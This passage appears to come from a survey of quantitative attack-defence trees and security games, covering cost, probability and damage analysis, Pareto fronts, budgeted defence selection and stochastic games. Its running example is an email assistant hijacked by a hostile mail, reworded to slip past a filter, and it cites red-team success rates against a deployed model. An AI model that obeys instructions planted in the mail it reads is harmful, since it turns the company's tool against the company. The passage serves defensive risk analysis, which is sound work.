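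Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, observe that earlier analyses attached values only to the attacker's actions, and they add separate values for the defender's. Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker, in *Quantitative Verification and Synthesis of Attack-Defence Scenarios*, translate trees into games in which actions can fail by chance. The players in these games see everything that has happened, and Aslanyan, Nielson and Parker list partial observation as future work.

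Hidden moves make no difference to the yes-or-no game, because a player who wins by taking every action can do so without watching the other side. They matter once a budget forces the players to choose. Suppose the company can run only H or only M, and the attacker can try only one route. The attacker wins by picking the route that the company left open. Whichever side sees the other's choice before making its own always wins. If neither sees the other's choice, neither can force a win, and Zermelo's result no longer applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the result needs open moves by using a game with the same structure, in which one player picks 0 or 1 and the other tries to match it without seeing it. The company and the attacker each do best by choosing at random with even odds, and the attacker then succeeds half the time. This probability comes entirely from the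 budgets and the secrecy, since every step in the tree still works for certain.

Later work on security games treats such secrecy as normal. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) calls it unrealistic to assume that each side sees all the other's moves, because monitoring is expensive and many malicious activities go undetected. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) compares three cases on attack graphs, which map how one vulnerability leads to another. The attacker may know the defender's latest move exactly, hold a probabilistic belief about it, or know nothing reliable. For the company that can afford only one defence, the attack always succeeds in the first case and succeeds half the time in the last.

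## Adding costs and probabilities to the tree

If the company in the email example can buy only approval before sending (H) or only a second login factor (M), the yes-or-no solution gives it no reason to prefer either, because the attacker wins in both cases. Prices can separate them. Suppose the attacker's steps have these invented costs, in thousands of dollars:

```
A  get a hostile mail to the inbox               1
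B  write instructions that the assistant obeys   4
X  reword the mail to pass the filter            3
C  steal a login                                12
```

### From the leaves to the root

Schneier's method of passing values up from the leaves is called bottom-up calculation, and it extends to trees with countermeasures. In 2012, Kordy and colleagues worked out which questions this method can answer. "What are the costs of the scenario?" is too vague, because it's unclear whose costs are meant and whether to calculate the lowest or the average. A usable question must specify the quantity, the player it concerns, whether to take the least, greatest or average value, and how actions combine. How actions combine matters for time, for example, because an attacker may be able to do some steps simultaneously.

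For the attacker's least cost, the number at every node is what the attacker must spend to get past it, even if the node is a defence. Any one part of a defender's OR can stop the attack, so the attacker has to pay to defeat them all. Required skill works in the same way, except that an attacker who can manage the hardest step can manage the easier ones, so the calculation takes a maximum where cost takes a sum. Kordy and Wideł (2018), in *On quantitative analysis of attack–defense trees with repeated labels*, list the rules for both:

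| Part of the tree | Least attack cost | Least skill |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's OR | minimum | minimum |
| Attacker's AND | sum | maximum |
| Defender's OR | sum | maximum |
| Defender's AND | minimum | minimum |
| Attack with a countermeasure | sum | maximum |
| Defence with a countermeasure | minimum | minimum |

A defence that the company runs starts with an infinite cost, which falls only if the attacker has an answer to it. A defence that the company lacks costs the attacker nothing. If the company has only the filter, the calculation is:

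```
filter, answered by rewording    min(infinite, 3)  =  3
mail route                       1 + 4 + 3         =  8
login route                      12 + 0            = 12
root                             min(8, 12)        =  8
```

Now suppose the steps A, B, X and C need skill levels 1, 3, 4 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The mail route needs level 4 and the login route level 2, so the least skill is 2. An analyst who reported "cost 8, skill 2" would be describing an attack that doesn't exist, because the route that costs 8 is the mail route, which needs level 4.

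Probabilities follow different rules. Here the number at a node is the chance that its owner succeeds, and the rules are the same for both players:

```
OR(t1, t2)    1 - (1 - p1) x (1 - p2)
AND(t1, t2)   p1 x p2
c(t1, t2)     p1 x (1 - p2)
```

Kordy and colleagues calculate the probability of a successful attack on a server, giving every action, including the firewall, a 0.4 chance of success. The insider must complete two steps, so that attack succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Stealing the machine succeeds with probability 0.4. The outsider succeeds only if the firewall fails, which has probability 0.6, so that attack succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The chance that at least one of the three attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.84 × 0.6 × 0.76, or about 0.62.

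That figure assumes an attacker who tries all three. In *Efficient attack–defense tree analysis using Pareto attribute domains*, Fila and Wideł (2019) instead take the maximum at an attacker's OR, which gives the chance that the best single attack succeeds, 0.4 for the server. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, much as red-team results differ with the number of attempts allowed. An analyst who reports a success probability from a tree should therefore state how many routes the attacker may try.

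### Actions that appear twice

Suppose an attacker needs access to both a company's mail and its files. Stealing one password (a) opens both and costs 5. Exploiting a flaw in the mail system (b) costs 3, and so does exploiting a flaw in the file system (c). The tree is AND(OR(a, b), OR(a, c)). The bottom-up calculation picks the flaw at each OR, because 3 is less than 5, and adds the two at the AND to get 6. But the attacker can get both for 5 by stealing the password once. The calculation misses this because it evaluates each OR separately and doesn't account for one action satisfying both.

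Repeated actions also produce wrong probabilities. If a works half the time, AND(a, a) should have probability 0.5, but the rule multiplies 0.5 by itself and gives 0.25. For OR(a, a), which should also be 0.5, it gives 0.75. Repeated actions can therefore make a system look safer or less safe than it is, depending on where they occur.

The error can also make the wrong attack look cheapest. Kordy and Wideł describe a thief who wants money from a bank account. At a cash machine, the thief needs the victim's card and PIN, and can learn the PIN with a hidden camera or by force. Online, the thief needs the user name, the password and the victim's phone, which receives a code by text message. One fake website collects both the user name and the password, at a cost of 70. The bottom-up calculation counts that cost twice, so the online attack comes to 210 instead of 140, and the camera attack appears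 cheapest at 165. A bank that trusted the calculation might protect its keypads when the cheapest attack is online.

Kordy and Wideł prove that, under mild conditions on the rules, the calculation is correct if no action is repeated, or if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. Skill meets the second condition because the maximum of 4 and 4 is 4, but cost, time and probability do not.

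Their repair for these measures runs the calculation several times. For each repeated action, the analyst considers two cases. Either the attacker has already paid for it, so that it is free wherever it appears and its price goes on at the end, or the attacker can't use it at all. For the bank account, with the fake website as the only repeated action, this takes two runs:

```
website already paid for    70 from the tree, plus 70   = 140
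website unavailable         165 from the tree           = 165
least cost                                              = 140
```

Each additional repeated action doubles the number of runs, so ten can require 1,024 runs and twenty more than a million. Actions that every successful attack requires do not add to this count, because the analyst can set their cost to zero in every run and add it once at the end. If a tree has many repeated actions but few exploit paths, listing the paths and calculating the cost of each is quicker. Fila and Wideł note that finding the lowest-cost attack is NP-hard even without defences, so no method is likely to be fast on every tree.

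The repair covers only identical actions. Kordy and Wideł do not address weaker connections, such as when knowing the victim makes a password easier to guess. A Bayesian network can represent these connections. It is a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table of its probabilities given its causes.

Suppose a company uses two mail filters, and 10% of hostile mails are in a style that is new to both. Each filter misses 80% of the unfamiliar mails and 5% of the familiar ones, or 12.5% overall. If the filters failed independently, both would miss about 1.6% of hostile mails. Because they share a cause of failure, the true figure is 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.05², or about 6.6%. A company that multiplied the two overall miss rates would therefore expect only about a quarter as many hostile mails to get through as actually do. Correcting for this requires estimating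 more numbers, since the table for an event with several causes needs a row for every combination of them.

Red-team results show that this matters in practice. An attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight attempts. The published rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts.

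### Attacks that are cheap, quick or likely

A real attacker cares about several measures, and some, such as skill level and money, are hard to put on one scale. Fila and Wideł keep every attack that no other attack matches or beats on all measures, rather than combining the measures into a single score. The attacks they keep form the Pareto front. Aslanyan had already used such fronts in *Formal Analysis of Graphical Security Models* (2017) to weigh an attack's probability against its cost.

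The bank account shows what a front adds. The costs below come from Kordy and Wideł, and the times and probabilities from Fila and Wideł. These are the three attacks that work even if the victim takes every precaution in the tree, without superfluous steps:

| Attack | Cost | Time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake website and stolen phone | 140 | 125 | 0.114 |
| Hidden camera and stolen card | 165 | 545 | 0.076 |
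| Force and stolen card | 170 | 135 | 0.057 |

The website attack is best on every measure, so it is the only one on the front. Suppose the bank then replaces its text-message codes with a check that a stolen phone can't pass. The front now contains both the camera attack, which is slightly cheaper and more likely to work, and force, which is four times faster. A thief in a hurry would choose force and a patient one would choose the camera, so the bank has to consider both. The new check has raised the cost of the cheapest attack by only 25.

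The method extends the bottom-up calculation by giving each node a list of undominated attacks instead of one number. With many measures, these lists can become very long. In an example by Fila and Wideł, no combination of choices dominates another, so ten choices between two actions each would produce a list of 1,024 attacks.

### What each level of defence spending buys

So far the defences have had no cost. Copae and colleagues gave the defender's actions their own costs, so we can compare what a company spends with what an attacker must then spend. In the leader-follower solution, the company buys a set of defences, and the attacker sees them and takes the cheapest attack that still works. The company wants to spend little and make the attacker spend a lot, and the Pareto front lists the most it can make the attacker spend at each level of its own spending.

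In the email example, let the filter (F) cost 2, approval (H) 9 and the second login factor (M) 4, again in thousands of dollars. The company has eight possible purchases:

| Defences | Company spends | Attacker's best response | Attacker spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | hostile mail | 5 |
| F | 2 | reworded mail | 8 |
| M | 4 | hostile mail | 5 |
| F and M | 6 | reworded mail | 8 |
| H | 9 | stolen login | 12 |
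| F and H | 11 | stolen login | 12 |
| H and M | 13 | none works | infinite |
| F, H and M | 15 | none works | infinite |

Four of these are on the front: nothing, the filter, approval, and approval with the second login factor. The yes-or-no game left open which of H and M the company should buy if it can buy only one. It should buy H, because M closes a route the attacker wasn't going to use. The filter made no difference in the yes-or-no game, but here it is the best purchase for a company with little to spend.

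Listing every purchase works for three defences but not for thirty, which allow about a billion combinations. If the tree has no shared nodes, the analyst can build the front from the leaves up. Each node carries a list of pairs, with the company's spending first and the attacker's second:

```
c(F, X)            (0, 0)    (2, 3)
H                  (0, 0)    (9, infinite)
OR(c(F, X), H)     (0, 0)    (2, 3)    (9, infinite)
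mail route         (0, 5)    (2, 8)    (9, infinite)
login route        (0, 12)   (4, infinite)
root               (0, 5)    (2, 8)    (9, 12)    (13, infinite)
```

The first line means that without the filter, neither the company nor the attacker spends anything, while with it, the company spends 2 and the attacker spends 3 on rewording. When two parts combine, the company's spending is always summed. The attacker's spending follows the rules for least cost, so it is a sum at the defender's OR and a minimum at the root. Pairs that are no better than a cheaper one are dropped. For example, the filter and approval together block the mail route for 11, but approval alone blocks it for 9.

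Copae and colleagues use a bottom-up method for trees without shared nodes. For trees with shared nodes, they use binary decision diagrams, which consider one action at a time and merge branches whose outcomes depend on the remaining actions in the same way. Both methods handled randomly generated trees with several hundred nodes.

The infinite values in the front mean only that the tree contains no attack that works. If the analyst adds R, the trick of getting a hurried employee to approve the message, at a cost of 5, the front becomes:

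| Defences | Company spends | Attacker spends |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5 |
| F | 2 | 8 |
| H | 9 | 10 |
| F and H | 11 | 12 |
| F, H and M | 15 | 13 |

The defender can no longer get complete protection for 13. Approval together with the second login factor, which had looked safe, is no longer worth buying without the filter, because the attacker would take the mail route for 10 with or without M.

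Errors in the estimates also matter. If a stolen login costs 7 instead of 12, and nobody has found the trick with the hurried employee, approval alone is no longer on the front, because it costs 9 to make the attacker spend 7 and the filter does the same for 2. *QuADTool* (2024) describes software that lets analysts attach an uncertainty to each value and carries it through to the result, with little extra computation on trees of average size. That would help with an uncertain login price, but not with an attack missing from the tree.

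An attacker's cost per victim is also hard to define. An attacker who can reuse one text, like the template that kept working in the public red-teaming contest, incurs the cost of B once and spreads it over every company that receives the text. A company that assumed the full cost of 4 would overestimate how much its defences deter attackers.

### Damage as well as cost

Attackers who fail to reach the root can still do harm. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, give the example of a thief who blows open a cash machine and gets no money, but leaves the owner with a wrecked machine. They therefore give every node a damage value, including those in the middle of the tree, and ask how much damage an attacker can do with a given budget.

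In their example, an attacker wants to stop production at a factory. A cyberattack would do it for a cost of 1. The attacker could also force the door (cost 2) and place a bomb (cost 3) to destroy the production robot. Stopping production does $200,000 of damage, losing the robot $100,000 and the broken door $10,000. These are the best attacks at each level of spending:

| Attack | Cost | Damage |
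|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | $0 |
| cyberattack | 1 | $200,000 |
| cyberattack and forced door | 3 | $210,000 |
| forced door and bomb | 5 | $310,000 |

An analysis that looked only for the cheapest successful attack would find only the cyberattack. If the factory blocks it completely, an attacker with a budget of 3 can do only $10,000 of damage instead of $210,000, but one with a budget of 5 can still do $310,000. The value of the defence therefore depends on who is likely to attack. The trees in this analysis contain no countermeasures, so an owner who wants to compare defences has to change the tree and recalculate the front for each one.

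The usual bottom-up method fails here because it discards unpromising attacks too early. Placing a bomb costs 3 and does no damage by itself, so at that leaf it looks worse than doing nothing. It does damage only one level higher, when combined with the forced door. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga solve this by recording whether each attack reaches the current node, alongside its cost and damage. Their method doesn't discard an attack that reaches the node in favour of a lower-cost one that doesn't, since the first may do more damage further up.

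They prove that even the simplest version of the problem is NP-complete. Their methods were still far faster than trying every attack, both in two case studies and on 500 random trees. The bottom-up method cut computing times from several hours to less than 0.1 seconds. For graphs with shared nodes, they use integer linear programming, a standard technique for choosing whole-number quantities under linear constraints. They leave open how to handle graphs that have both shared nodes and actions that can fail.

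### Choosing defences within a budget

In *Optimal Security Hardening on Attack Tree Models of Networks*, Dewri, Ray and colleagues start from a system administrator's usual problem, which is deciding what to fix when the budget may not cover every hole. The front for the email assistant already solves this problem if the company's aim is to make the cheapest attack as expensive as possible. With 9 to spend, the company should buy approval.

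Other aims are possible, such as leaving as few attacks open as possible or limiting the damage. Kordy and Wideł (2017), in *How well can I secure my system?*, combine attack-defence trees with integer linear programming to choose defences under a budget. For the email assistant, a program that minimises the number of open exploit paths could look like this:

```
F, H, M, open1, open2, open3 are each 0 or 1
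2F + 9H + 4M  <=  budget
open1  >=  1 - F - H        hostile mail
open2  >=  1 - H            hostile mail, reworded
open3  >=  1 - M            stolen login
minimise open1 + open2 + open3
```

With a budget of 9, this program has two equally good solutions. The company can buy approval, which leaves the stolen login open at a cost of 12 to the attacker, or it can buy the filter and the second login factor, which leaves the reworded mail open at a cost of 8. The two solutions tie because the program counts open paths without considering how difficult each attack is.

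A company may also ask whether a defence is worth buying. Muller, Harpes and Muller (2017), in *Fast and Optimal Countermeasure Selection for Attack Defence Trees*, note that when a risk is low, a defence can cost more than it saves. They search for the best set of defences with branch and bound, a technique that rules out a group of combinations once it shows that none of them could beat a set already found.

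*Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the budget but simplifies the choice. It collects the mitigations that appear on the top-ranked attack paths and treats the selection as a 0–1 knapsack problem. Each mitigation has a price and a defensive value, and the company buys each one whole or not at all to get the highest total value within its budget. This method is easy to compute and explain, but adding up the values doesn't account for how defences work together.

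In the email example, the filter alone raises the cost of the cheapest attack by 3, approval alone raises it by 7, and the second login factor alone doesn't raise it. With a budget of 13, a knapsack calculation using these values picks the filter and approval, and the attacker steals a login for 12. Approval and the second login factor would have blocked every attack in the original tree for the same budget. Measuring one defence at a time misses this, because the second login factor becomes useful only once approval is in place.

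In all these methods, a defence is either present or absent. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) lets the defender choose how strict each control should be, on attack graphs that combine steps in sequence and in parallel. Stricter settings delay attackers but also burden legitimate users, so the strictest setting is not always the best. The attacker decides which control to try next after seeing which attempts have failed. A success at time T is worth e^(−λT), where λ sets how fast a delayed success loses value. If λ is 0.1 per day, a break-in after ten days is worth 0.37 times as much as an immediate one.

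The defender picks the settings that do best against the strongest such attacker. The attacker's best result is a convex function of the settings, which makes the defender's problem easier because any local minimum is also the global minimum. The paper also warns that assuming that the attacker follows a rule of thumb can badly hurt the defender.

Being able to react to failure also changes the cost calculation in a tree. An attacker on the email assistant might try the mail route first and buy a stolen login only if that fails, so the expected spending depends on the order of the attempts and on when the attacker gives up. The bottom-up rules don't account for either. Eisentraut and Křetínský (2019), in *Expected cost analysis of attack-defense trees*, conclude that a proper analysis of costs together with success probabilities has to model a sequence of decisions. One of their algorithms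 translates the tree into a game with chance moves.

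## Solving the tree as a game with chance

Three years before Eisentraut and Křetínský, Aslanyan and colleagues translated attack-defence trees into stochastic games, which are games with chance moves. The solution of such a game is the probability that the attack succeeds when both sides play as well as they can. This probability is more useful to a buyer than knowing only which side wins.

### A virus in three phases

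Their running example is an attacker who wants to infect a computer. The virus file has to reach the computer by email or on a USB stick, then get past an anti-virus program. Finally the attacker has to execute it, which the defender can counter by restoring the system's registry to an earlier state. With SAND for steps in a fixed order, the tree is:

```
SAND( OR(email, usb),
      anti-virus fails,
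      c(execute, restore) )
```

Each of the three parts is a phase, a piece of the tree with no fixed order inside it. The game plays the phases one after another, and each phase has the same steps:

1. The defender chooses which of the phase's defences to attempt, possibly none.
2. The attacker sees that choice and chooses which of the phase's attacks to attempt.
3. Chance decides which attempts work, and therefore whether the attacker gets through the phase.

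Both players then learn whether the attacker got through, and they can base later choices on it. The example uses these values:

| Action | Player | Chance of success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file by email | attacker | 0.2 | 20 |
| Distribute a USB stick | attacker | 0.6 | 80 |
| Run the anti-virus program | defender | 0.7 | 70 |
| Execute the file | attacker | 0.75 | 50 |
| Restore the registry | defender | 0.85 | 65 |

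Suppose first that both players follow fixed plans. The attacker sends the email and executes the file if it gets past the anti-virus program. The defender runs the anti-virus program if the file arrives, and restores the registry if the program misses it. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.00675.

An analyst can find the best play by backward induction. The defender picks the lowest available value and the attacker picks the highest. The one extra rule is that the value of a chance step is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

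```
Phase 3   restore          0.15 x 0.75     = 0.1125    defender picks this
          do not restore   0.75            = 0.75

Phase 2   anti-virus       0.3 x 0.1125    = 0.03375   defender picks this
          no anti-virus    1 x 0.1125      = 0.1125

Phase 1   email            0.2 x 0.03375   = 0.00675
          usb              0.6 x 0.03375   = 0.02025
          both             0.68 x 0.03375  = 0.02295   attacker picks this
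```

The attacker's best strategy is to try both ways in, because at least one of them works with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68. Aslanyan and colleagues report the result as 0.0229, more than three times the figure for the fixed plans. Testing the email attack alone would have missed most of the risk, even with the right probability for every step.

They did this calculation with a model checker that Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche describe in *PRISM-games*. A model checker searches every state of a model to establish whether a stated property holds, and this one handles games in which each state belongs to one player. An analyst can ask whether the attacker can guarantee a success rate of at least 0.03, and the answer for the virus is no. The program also produces the strategy behind each answer. Aslanyan and colleagues published a converter, ADT2PRISM, that writes the game from a description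 of the tree.

### What the attacker pays for a better chance

An attacker may not want to pay for the best chance. These are the options against a defender who uses both defences. The expected cost includes executing the file only when it has got that far:

| Attacker's plan | Expected cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 23 | 0.00675 |
| USB stick | 89 | 0.02025 |
| Both | 110 | 0.02295 |

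Adding the email to the USB stick costs 21 more on average and raises the chance of success by less than 0.003, so many attackers would leave it out. PRISM-games can plot this trade-off between cost and success as a Pareto front, and points on the front may require the attacker to randomise. An attacker who tosses a coin to choose between the email and the USB stick spends 56 on average and succeeds with probability 0.0135. Without randomising, the best option within the same average budget is the email, which succeeds half as often.

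Averages are useful for an attacker who works through many targets. An attacker with a fixed budget of 100 cannot use the USB plan, because it costs 130 whenever the file is executed. The best plan this attacker can complete is the email, and the chance of success drops to 0.00675. Eisentraut and Křetínský therefore also calculate the probability of success within a given maximum cost.

How the analyst divides the tree into phases also affects the costs. If email and USB are in one phase, the attacker has to choose both at the start and pays 100. If the tree lets the attacker try the USB stick only after the email has failed, the attacker pays 20 + 0.8 × 80 = 84 on average for the same 0.68 chance of success.

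### The warehouse

The larger case in the 2016 paper is a warehouse that keeps track of its goods with radio tags. An attacker wants to get in and remove some of the tags. The tree has three phases, with the chance of success after each action:

```
PHASE 1   get onto the premises         either way is enough
   climb the fence .75
      x== barbed wire .6
          x== carpet .6  or  protective clothing .7
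   walk through the gate .4

PHASE 2   get into the warehouse        either way is enough
   enter by the door .5
      x== biometric sensors .7
   enter by the loading door .6

PHASE 3   avoid the security cameras .8
      x== laser .65  or  looped video .75
                            x== guards .8
```

The game has 1,072 states and 2,052 transitions, and the attacker's best chance of success is 0.41. Aslanyan and colleagues also asked whether an attack could succeed with probability at least 0.1 at an expected cost of at most 150. An attacker who walks through the gate, uses the loading door and points a laser at the cameras meets both conditions, with a 0.17 probability of success and an expected cost of about 107. Reaching 0.41 means attempting every attack in the tree, at an expected cost of 478. Their trade-off curve covers this whole range, and a warehouse owner should probably worry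 more about the low-cost end, where a burglar gets over 40% of the maximum chance of success for less than a quarter of the money.

The 0.41 can be calculated without solving a game. If both players attempt everything, the ordinary bottom-up rules give 0.8176 for the first phase, 0.66 for the second and 0.762 for the third, and their product is 0.41. The two methods agree because only the probability of success matters here, so each player does best by attempting everything, as in the yes-or-no game.

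### Why defences need a price

When a query considers only the attack's chance of success, the defender's solution therefore always includes every defence that lowers that chance, regardless of cost. In the warehouse example, barbed wire lowers the chance only from 0.43 to 0.41 when the other defences are in place, but the solution still includes it.

The 2016 method allows each of the defender's actions to have a cost. But the game diagrams set all those costs to zero, including those for the anti-virus program and the registry, which the paper's table lists as 70 and 65. Copae and colleagues later set out to fill this gap.

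Cost can enter as a constraint, such as a limit on spending. Suppose that each of the four warehouse defences costs 10. The leaf probabilities in the paper then give these best purchases:

| Budget | Best defences | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.68 |
| 10 | sensors | 0.56 |
| 20 | cameras and guards | 0.52 |
| 30 | sensors, cameras and guards | 0.43 |
| 40 | all four | 0.41 |

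An owner with 10 to spend should buy the sensors, but one with 20 should buy the cameras and guards instead. In this tree, all the guards do is stop the attacker from looping the video, so they are useless without cameras, and cameras without guards are easy to defeat. As with the email assistant, judging the defences one at a time would miss the best pair.

Cost can also enter as a payoff. The owner then minimises the expected loss from theft plus the spending on defences. If a successful theft costs the owner 400, the totals are:

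```
no defences           0.68  x 400         = 272
sensors               0.561 x 400 + 10    = 234
cameras and guards    0.518 x 400 + 20    = 227
all but barbed wire   0.427 x 400 + 30    = 201
all four              0.411 x 400 + 40    = 204
```

The barbed wire is no longer worth buying, because it costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of only about 6.5. Counting cost in the payoff, rather than treating it as a constraint, requires the owner to assign a value to the loss as well as set a budget, but it can show that part of the budget is better left unspent.

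### How fast the game grows

Once actions have prices, the players may not attempt all of them, so the analyst has to compare sets of actions. If a phase has *d* defences and *a* attacks, the defender can choose from 2^d sets and the attacker can answer each with any of 2^a sets, which makes 2^(d+a) combinations.

The number of combinations is manageable for the warehouse. Its phases contain five, three and four actions, so they have 32, 8 and 16 combinations. If all 12 actions were in a single phase, there would be 4,096 combinations, and each further action would double that number.

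Splitting a tree into phases therefore helps, but the game for the second phase has to follow every possible ending of the first, so the translation generally makes a separate copy of that game for each ending. If the attacker has to get through every phase, as in both examples, the translation can merge all the successful endings into one and all the failed endings into another.

The problem is simpler if the defences are already in place, as when a red team attacks a finished product. Only the attacker has choices to make, so the game becomes a Markov decision process, a model in which one decision-maker faces random outcomes. Programs can solve a Markov decision process in time polynomial in the number of states, while no polynomial method is known for stochastic games with two players. However, each attack the analyst adds can double the number of states.

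### What the probabilities take for granted

Aslanyan and colleagues assume that basic actions succeed or fail independently, and they don't address how to estimate probabilities and costs. Both decisions can change the answer considerably.

The two defences against the virus may fail together, as the two mail filters did. The anti-virus program fails with probability 0.3 and the registry restore with probability 0.15, so if the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.045. But a virus written to evade the anti-virus program may also be harder to remove by restoring the registry. In the worst case, the restore fails only on viruses that the program missed. Both defences then fail with probability 0.15, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.68 × 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.0765, more than three times the published value. Safeguards on AI systems can also share weaknesses.

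The two ways in may also be linked, since a person who opens strange attachments may be the one who plugs in strange USB sticks. This link matters less, because with those individual probabilities the chance that at least one works must lie between 0.6 and 0.8, so 0.68 is off by at most 0.12.

An error in a single leaf can also reverse the answer to a threshold question. The attacker could not guarantee a success rate of 0.03 when the anti-virus program worked 70% of the time. If it works 60% of the time, the attacker's best chance is 0.68 × 0.4 × 0.1125 = 0.0306, and the answer changes to yes. A model checker gives both answers with the same certainty, because it proves properties of the model and does not test how often real anti-virus programs work.

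The game gives the attacker more information than the defender. The attacker sees which defences the defender attempts in the current phase, though not yet whether they work. The defender doesn't see the attacker's current attempts. Aslanyan and colleagues chose this assumption to be cautious, because an attack that fails with this advantage will also fail without it.

The defender does learn the result of every earlier phase, which is a generous assumption. In the fixed plan, the defender runs the anti-virus program only if the virus has arrived, but a defender who already knew it had arrived would have little need to scan for it. Similarly, a company with an email assistant often can't tell that a message has hijacked the assistant until the damage is done, if at all.

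### Hiding the defender's choice

Assuming that the attacker can see all the defences is cautious, but it can make a defence look worthless. Suppose the company with the email assistant has one security analyst, who can watch either the assistant's outgoing messages or the staff logins. An attacker can try one route, either by email or with a stolen login. Say each route works with probability 0.4 if unwatched and 0.1 if watched.

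| | Analyst watches mail | Analyst watches logins |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses mail | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Attacker uses a stolen login | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If the attacker knows which route the analyst is watching, the attacker takes the other one and succeeds with probability 0.4, the same as with no analyst. The company can do better by choosing which route to watch with a secret coin toss, as it could when it was able to run only H or only M. Each route then works with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, so the attacker does equally well on either. The company can't push this lower, because an attacker who also tosses a coin succeeds with probability 0.25 wherever the analyst looks. The secret coin toss therefore cuts the attacker's chance of success by more than a third without extra spending on monitoring.

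The game in the 2016 paper can't produce the 0.25, because its players take turns and the attacker moves second. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, extended PRISM-games to games in which players choose at the same time. Their method relies on the minimax theorem: a zero-sum game with simultaneous choices from finite lists still has a value, *v*, if both players may randomise and care about the average result. To find it, the program solves a linear programme at each state. For the analyst, with *y* as the probability of watching the mail, it is:

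```
minimise v
0.1 y + 0.4 (1 - y)  <=  v      attacker uses mail
0.4 y + 0.1 (1 - y)  <=  v      attacker uses a stolen login
0 <= y <= 1
                                solution: y = 0.5, v = 0.25
```

An even split is best only because the routes are equally dangerous. If an unwatched login attack worked with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4, the analyst should watch the mail 60% of the time, and the attack would succeed with probability 0.22. If the analyst watched only the mail, the more dangerous route, the attacker would use the logins and succeed with probability 0.3.

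These gains disappear if the attacker can try both routes. The analyst watches only one of them, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46, with or without secrecy. Leaks also reduce the gains. If half the time the attacker finds out which route the analyst is watching, the average success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.325. Before relying on randomised monitoring to achieve the 0.25, a company should therefore check how many attempts an attacker gets and whether earlier attempts reveal the monitoring.

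### When the defender cannot see the attacker

Simultaneous choices hide only the current move, and both players see everything afterwards, so they don't cover an intruder who stays undetected for weeks. Parker, who had worked on the 2016 paper, and Narges Khakpour addressed this case in *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis*. They use attack graphs instead of trees because software can generate the graphs from a network scan.

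In their games, the defender sees only some of the attacker's actions, while the attacker sees every defence. Their solution method converts such a game into one with no hidden moves. It merges each hidden action into the next visible one, multiplying the probabilities of success and adding the costs. For example, a hidden step that works with probability 0.92, followed by a visible one that works with probability 0.74, becomes a single visible step that works with probability of about 0.68.

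Khakpour and Parker prove that the conversion gives the right answer for the defender if every event that triggers a defence is visible. They consider this restriction realistic, since nobody can react to an event they can't see. The proof doesn't cover questions that count the attacker's steps, because the conversion changes the number of steps.

Their main case is a small network in which an attacker on the internet tries to put a database server out of action. The attack graph has 50 nodes and 18 attack steps. They analysed the network as if it ran a tax system, an image-hosting site or a hotel-booking site, which differ in how much each defence costs. Shutting down a service is very expensive for the tax system, for example. The attacker has 14 types of action, and the analysis varied how many of them give the defender a turn to respond:

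| Types of attacker action that give the defender a turn | Least cost: tax | Least cost: images | Least cost: hotel | Best chance of blocking the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 732 | 732 | 732 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 277 | 266 | 318 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 205 | 185 | 245 | 0.68 |

The costs in these games include both spending on defences and damage from the attack. With four response points instead of two, the defender is more than twice as likely to block the attack. Going from four to six hardly changes that chance but lowers the costs by about a quarter, presumably because the defender can act before the attacker has done as much damage. An analyst who looked only at the probabilities would see little reason to pay for the extra detection.

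The recommended defences also depend on the business. With two response points, the strategy for the tax system includes patching a flaw in the proxy server, but the strategies for the other two sites do not, so no single ranking of defences would have been right for all three, even though the network and the attacks were the same.

Khakpour and Parker then ran about 1,240 experiments on a real network of 16 hosts with 155 types of vulnerability. Checking a property took up to about two minutes on models with 1.4 million states, and the largest combinations of attacks and defences were too big to analyse. Hiding actions made the games smaller because the conversion merges steps. In one experiment, hiding four types of action cut the model from about 9.7 million states and transitions to 0.6 million.

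This method can't show the benefit of the secret coin toss, because the attacker still sees every defence. It also covers only known attacks. Its probabilities for software flaws come from a public scoring system that rates how easy each flaw is to exploit, and most other steps are given a value of 0.8. These ratings don't measure how often attacks succeed, so the 0.68 chance of blocking the attack is useful for comparing defences within the model but is weak evidence of how often the real network would block it.

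## Trees that experts have built for systems using language models

Security researchers have begun to draw attack-defence trees for systems built around a language model, often before the system is finished. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) analyse a typical design for an assistant that answers questions from a hospital's patients and clinicians. A component called the orchestrator splits each request into tasks, fetches health records, calls outside tools such as translators and medical knowledge bases, and passes the results to the model.

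### Three goals, with two stages on each path

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and cutting off access to the records. Most paths to a goal have two stages. The attacker first gains a foothold (the "precondition" in the paper) and then uses it to carry out the attack (the "execution"). Defences can attach to either stage.

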